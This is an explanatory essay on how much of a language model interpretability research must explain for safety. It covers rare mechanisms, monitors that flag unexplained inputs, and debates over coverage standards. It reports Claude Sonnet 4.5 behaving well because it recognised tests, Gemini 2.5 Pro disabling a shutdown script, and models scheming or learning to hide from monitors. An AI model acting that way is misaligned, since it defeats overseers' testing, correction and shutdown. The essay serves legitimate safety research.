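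In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford answers a broader objection, that as models grow more complex, faithful explanations of them will too, until the explanations are useless. He replies that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists aren't discouraged by the complexity of living things. The comparison is a better argument for partial understanding than for full understanding, since biologists have useful explanations of many processes but no complete account of any animal.

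### What a larger model adds

How fast the unexplained remainder grows depends on what models gain from scale. Michaud's January 2026 reassessment of the quantization model describes three possibilities, with very different consequences for tools such as sparse autoencoders.

A larger model may add ever rarer mechanisms, as the original theory assumes. A dictionary then needs at least one more latent for each new mechanism, and the amount of text it needs grows even faster. If a model goes from a million skills to a billion, the dictionary has to grow a thousandfold. Under the power law, the rarest skill becomes about 1,800 times rarer at $\alpha = 0.083$ and about 10,000 times rarer at $\alpha = 0.34$, so the text has to grow by the same factor to contain as many examples of it. If the dictionary needs as many examples of a skill as the model did, it needs about as much text as the model's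 training set contains.

Scale may instead reorganise the mechanisms a model already has. For example, a larger model might replace several rules of thumb for addition with one general method. If the number of mechanisms stays about the same, so do the number of latents and the amount of text. Each latent would still be a longer list of numbers, because larger models have longer activation vectors. Researchers would have to redo their explanations, but the remainder wouldn't grow.

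The third possibility is that a larger model adds mechanisms that are hard to learn but often useful. Keeping track of what each character in a story knows might be one. A skill used on one token in a thousand comes up a million times in a billion tokens, so a modest amount of text contains enough examples. The dictionary needs extra latents only for the new mechanisms. Understanding these mechanisms would be the hard part, since they may involve many steps and build on many other skills.

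Michaud guesses that the truth is a mix of the three. He also hopes that the mechanisms that matter for safety are among the common ones, in which case researchers could leave much of the tail unexplained.

### Rare mechanisms that matter

There is a reasonable argument for this hope. To deceive someone through a long conversation, a model has to keep track of what the person believes and plan what to say next. It would use the same skills to write fiction or teach a class. So deception could be rare even if most of the mechanisms behind it were common, and researchers who understood those mechanisms would know a lot about what the model could do.

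Researchers who understand a model's common skills might still not know when it would use them to mislead someone, because a rare mechanism could decide whether it helps or misleads. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggests a harmless way to test whether researchers can find such a condition. They would train a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then see whether they can work this out from its internals.

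The hope also depends on where researchers measure frequency. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft notes and manage orders. The table gives invented figures for three of the model's mechanisms. The harm per use is an average over all uses, most of which do no harm.

| Mechanism | Uses per billion tokens of training text | Uses per billion tokens at the hospital | Average harm per use | Total harm at the hospital |
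|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "a" or "an" | 5 million | 5 million | $0.0001 | $500 |
| Converting micrograms to milligrams | 100 | 20,000 | $5 | $100,000 |
| Continuing a task after an instruction to stop | 1 | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Choosing "a" or "an" accounts for more than 99.99% of these uses in the training text, but less than 0.1% of the harm. Converting units is 200 times more common at the hospital than in the training text, so researchers who counted uses in the hospital's documents would give it more attention. They would still give little attention to the third mechanism, which is rare in both places but causes 83% of the harm.

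Ranking mechanisms by frequency multiplied by harm would be better. But nobody can estimate the harm from a mechanism they haven't found, so researchers have to start from harmful behaviours they can imagine.

### Searching for a chosen behaviour

One response to the problem of rare skills is to study only a chosen behaviour that matters. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

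Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by using a steering vector, which they computed as the difference between the model's activations on two prompts that differed in whether the situation looked like a test. Subtracting this vector made the model less inclined to treat its situation as a test, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts.

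The researchers didn't need a list of Sonnet's mechanisms, and they had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. But a score of 0% was suspicious, which gave them a reason to look. It is also hard to verify that such a change comes from removing awareness of the test and isn't a side effect. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave.

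Some questions about a model can be answered without looking inside it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied.

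Targeted search, such as with a specialised dictionary, works less well when researchers don't know what to look for. Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody expected, such as latents that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or place.

Researchers can practise this kind of search by training a hidden goal into a model and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Success may not carry over to a model that developed a goal on its own. The sceptics in the 2023 discussion warned that a goal inserted by simple training might be much easier to find. But if the team inserting the goal is allowed to use any method, it could defeat tools that would have worked on a goal the model developed itself.

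### Flagging unexplained inputs

Another reply is to look for gaps in the explanation while the model is running. A monitor would reconstruct each prediction from the known mechanisms and compare it with the model's actual prediction. If the two differed too much, the monitor would flag the input, and a person could review it before the model acted. Nobody would have to explain the rare mechanism responsible, or even know it existed.

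The main difficulty is false alarms. If researchers have explained 90% of skill uses and each prediction needs ten independent skills, about 65% of predictions involve something unexplained. Even if only one prediction in a thousand did, a monitor that flagged every such prediction would flag 39% of 500-token answers. For the monitor to flag only 1% of those answers, the share of predictions involving something unexplained would have to fall to about one in 50,000.

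These figures assume that gaps are spread at random. If the gaps cluster in specialised text, most answers would pass, but the monitor might flag nearly everything on a few subjects. Developers would probably have to set the monitor to ignore small differences, since current dictionaries leave some error on ordinary tokens too. The monitor could then miss a mechanism that changes each prediction only slightly.

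A flag also shows only that an input is unexplained. Most flagged inputs would be harmless, and a harmful answer produced entirely by familiar mechanisms would not be flagged.

### Letting AI systems do the explaining

Explaining skills could become much cheaper if AI systems did it. Google DeepMind reports that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. If the cost fell a thousandfold, a budget for explaining 500 skills would cover 500,000. The table shows the effect on a model with a billion skills. The last two columns assume that each prediction needs ten independent skills.

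| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Uses covered by 500 skills | Uses covered by 500,000 skills | Predictions fully explained by 500 skills | Predictions fully explained by 500,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 52% | 82% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.34 | 90% | 99.1% | 35% | 91% |

Measured by use, reducing the effort of explanation nearly solves the problem for the model with the light tail, but in the model with the heavy tail almost a fifth of uses remain unexplained and six in seven predictions still have a gap in their explanation. By count of distinct mechanisms, both models are almost entirely unexplained, since 500,000 is 0.05% of a billion.

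A larger budget would help with the heavy tail. If explaining one skill takes a researcher a week, explaining 90% of this model's uses would take more than 160,000 researcher-years. Reducing the labor a thousandfold would bring that down to about 160, which a large AI company could fund. Even then, explaining 99% would take as much as about 11,000 researcher-years.

Someone would also have to check the results. At 90% coverage, the heavy-tailed model needs 8.5 million explanations, far more than people could read. If 1% were wrong, there would be 85,000 errors. A random sample would give a good estimate of the error rate, but it wouldn't show which explanations were wrong, and it might well miss the few about dangerous mechanisms.

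### The debate over a 99% standard

In 2023, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, debated two sceptics from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. Their main dispute was over how much of a model researchers need to explain.

Greenblatt points out that basic skills such as grammar account for most of a model's reduction in loss. By his rough calculation, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a baseline that uses only simple word statistics would predict text no better than the older GPT-3.5. The abilities that worry people most are the ones that newer models have and older ones lack, so an explanation that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that were never dangerous. He thought the right standard for a large model was about 99%.

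Nanda found this compelling but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. Researchers might therefore be able to study those places directly. As evidence, he cited Michaud and colleagues' finding that larger models predict more tokens almost perfectly. This supports him only weakly, because their models were far smaller than GPT-3.5 and single sudden drops in loss were the exception.

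The participants discussed a test that would focus on such differences. Suppose a new model solves 50% of a set of coding problems and an old one solves 20%. An explanation good enough to solve 40% would have to cover much of the ability that only the new model has. Sceptics replied that solving even these problems involves so much of the model that explaining how the model solves them would be nearly as hard as reaching 98% on ordinary text. They objected similarly to explaining only the components relevant to safety, because researchers probably couldn't understand those without understanding the others.

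The two sides were closer on whether interpretability could rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Nanda was fairly pessimistic about listing every feature to show that none is deceptive, and thought this might require explaining something like 99.9% of the model. The sceptics added that even a complete explanation might not be enough. If it took the form of an enormous program, people might understand every part and still miss a scheme that arose from how the parts interacted.

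One participant doubted that there was a single threshold and suggested asking how far each level of coverage should change the odds that a model is safe. The answer depends heavily on how likely a dangerous skill is to be a rare one. Suppose a model with a billion skills has a 10% chance of containing one deceptive skill, which researchers would recognise if they explained it. They explain the skills behind 90% of uses, at $\alpha = 0.083$, and find no deception. If the chance that a given skill is the deceptive one is proportional to how often the model uses it, the probability that the model is deceptive falls from 10% to 1.1%. If every skill is equally likely to be the deceptive one, the probability falls only to 9.9%, because the researchers have explained just 0.85% of the skills.

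The same work is therefore strong evidence of safety if Michaud's hope is right and almost none if it is wrong. Showing that a model is deceptive would be easier, because one clear case is enough. The sceptics agreed that interpretability might help researchers find inputs that make a model misbehave, though they thought other methods might do this as well.

### Full and partial understanding

By 2025, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models. The summary of his July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests the more modest aim of detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other safety techniques filling in the gaps.

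The two 90% figures have very different consequences. Suppose a harmful plan involves one concept that is active at 20 points in a conversation. If the concept is among the known 90% and each detection is independent, a monitor that catches it nine times in ten will almost certainly catch it at least once. If the concept is among the other 10%, the monitor will miss it all 20 times. Partial coverage is therefore much safer when the monitor occasionally misses concepts it covers than when it doesn't cover some concepts at all, and a long tail of rare concepts leaves some uncovered.

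In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and their colleagues argue that interpretability has already produced useful results from very incomplete knowledge, while near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. They conclude that researchers should choose a task that matters for safety, try the simplest methods first and judge their progress by whether the task gets done. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, and later found it hard to say what a given amount of remaining error meant.

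The team doesn't list rare skills among its main reasons for the change. It cites superposition, the persistent error in dictionaries, and AI agents whose behaviour depends on many steps and tools. It also mentions self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers remove one, so the experiment understates what the missing component did. These problems would remain even if a model had only a few hundred skills. The team still regards full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

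*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that judging interpretability by results on tasks will crowd out understanding. On this argument, studying a model's internals takes effort that simpler black-box methods don't require, so the work that survives will be whatever beats those methods on a metric, whether or not it explains anything.

Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary at OpenAI, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that if researchers know why safety methods work, the methods are more likely to keep working on future models, or researchers would at least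 have some warning before they failed.

Gao's main evidence of progress is a method for training sparse models, which have very few connections. The circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the sparse models, his team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the whole circuit in a day. But these are new models built to be easier to interpret, and Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections in them are generally much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. He suggests aiming next for an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

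Full understanding might become more practical if the mechanisms fall into larger patterns. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, expresses the hope that such patterns would make very large networks manageable. Its examples come mostly from vision models, where researchers had found small patterns that repeat within a network. Superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models. In Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, the writer is confident that researchers can build the tools to design AI systems intentionally, but unsure whether they can do so before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in such tools being built.

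The strongest objection to Gao's position appears in a comment on his essay. The commenter argues that no person could hold all the detail of an advanced AI system in mind. Letting people look up the relevant part for each question doesn't fully solve this, because to be certain of an answer, even about one behaviour, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

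Another comment defends the ambitious approach without claiming it can provide certainty. If developers use a monitor's output to correct a model, they may teach the model to hide what the monitor detects. A deeper understanding could let them fix the problem at its source, and might be harder for the model to evade. This commenter thinks the existing research could produce something useful given ten years and perhaps a lot of AI labour. The first commenter also wants the ambitious work to continue, but sees little reason to call it ambitious if it only aims to give people more reliable answers.
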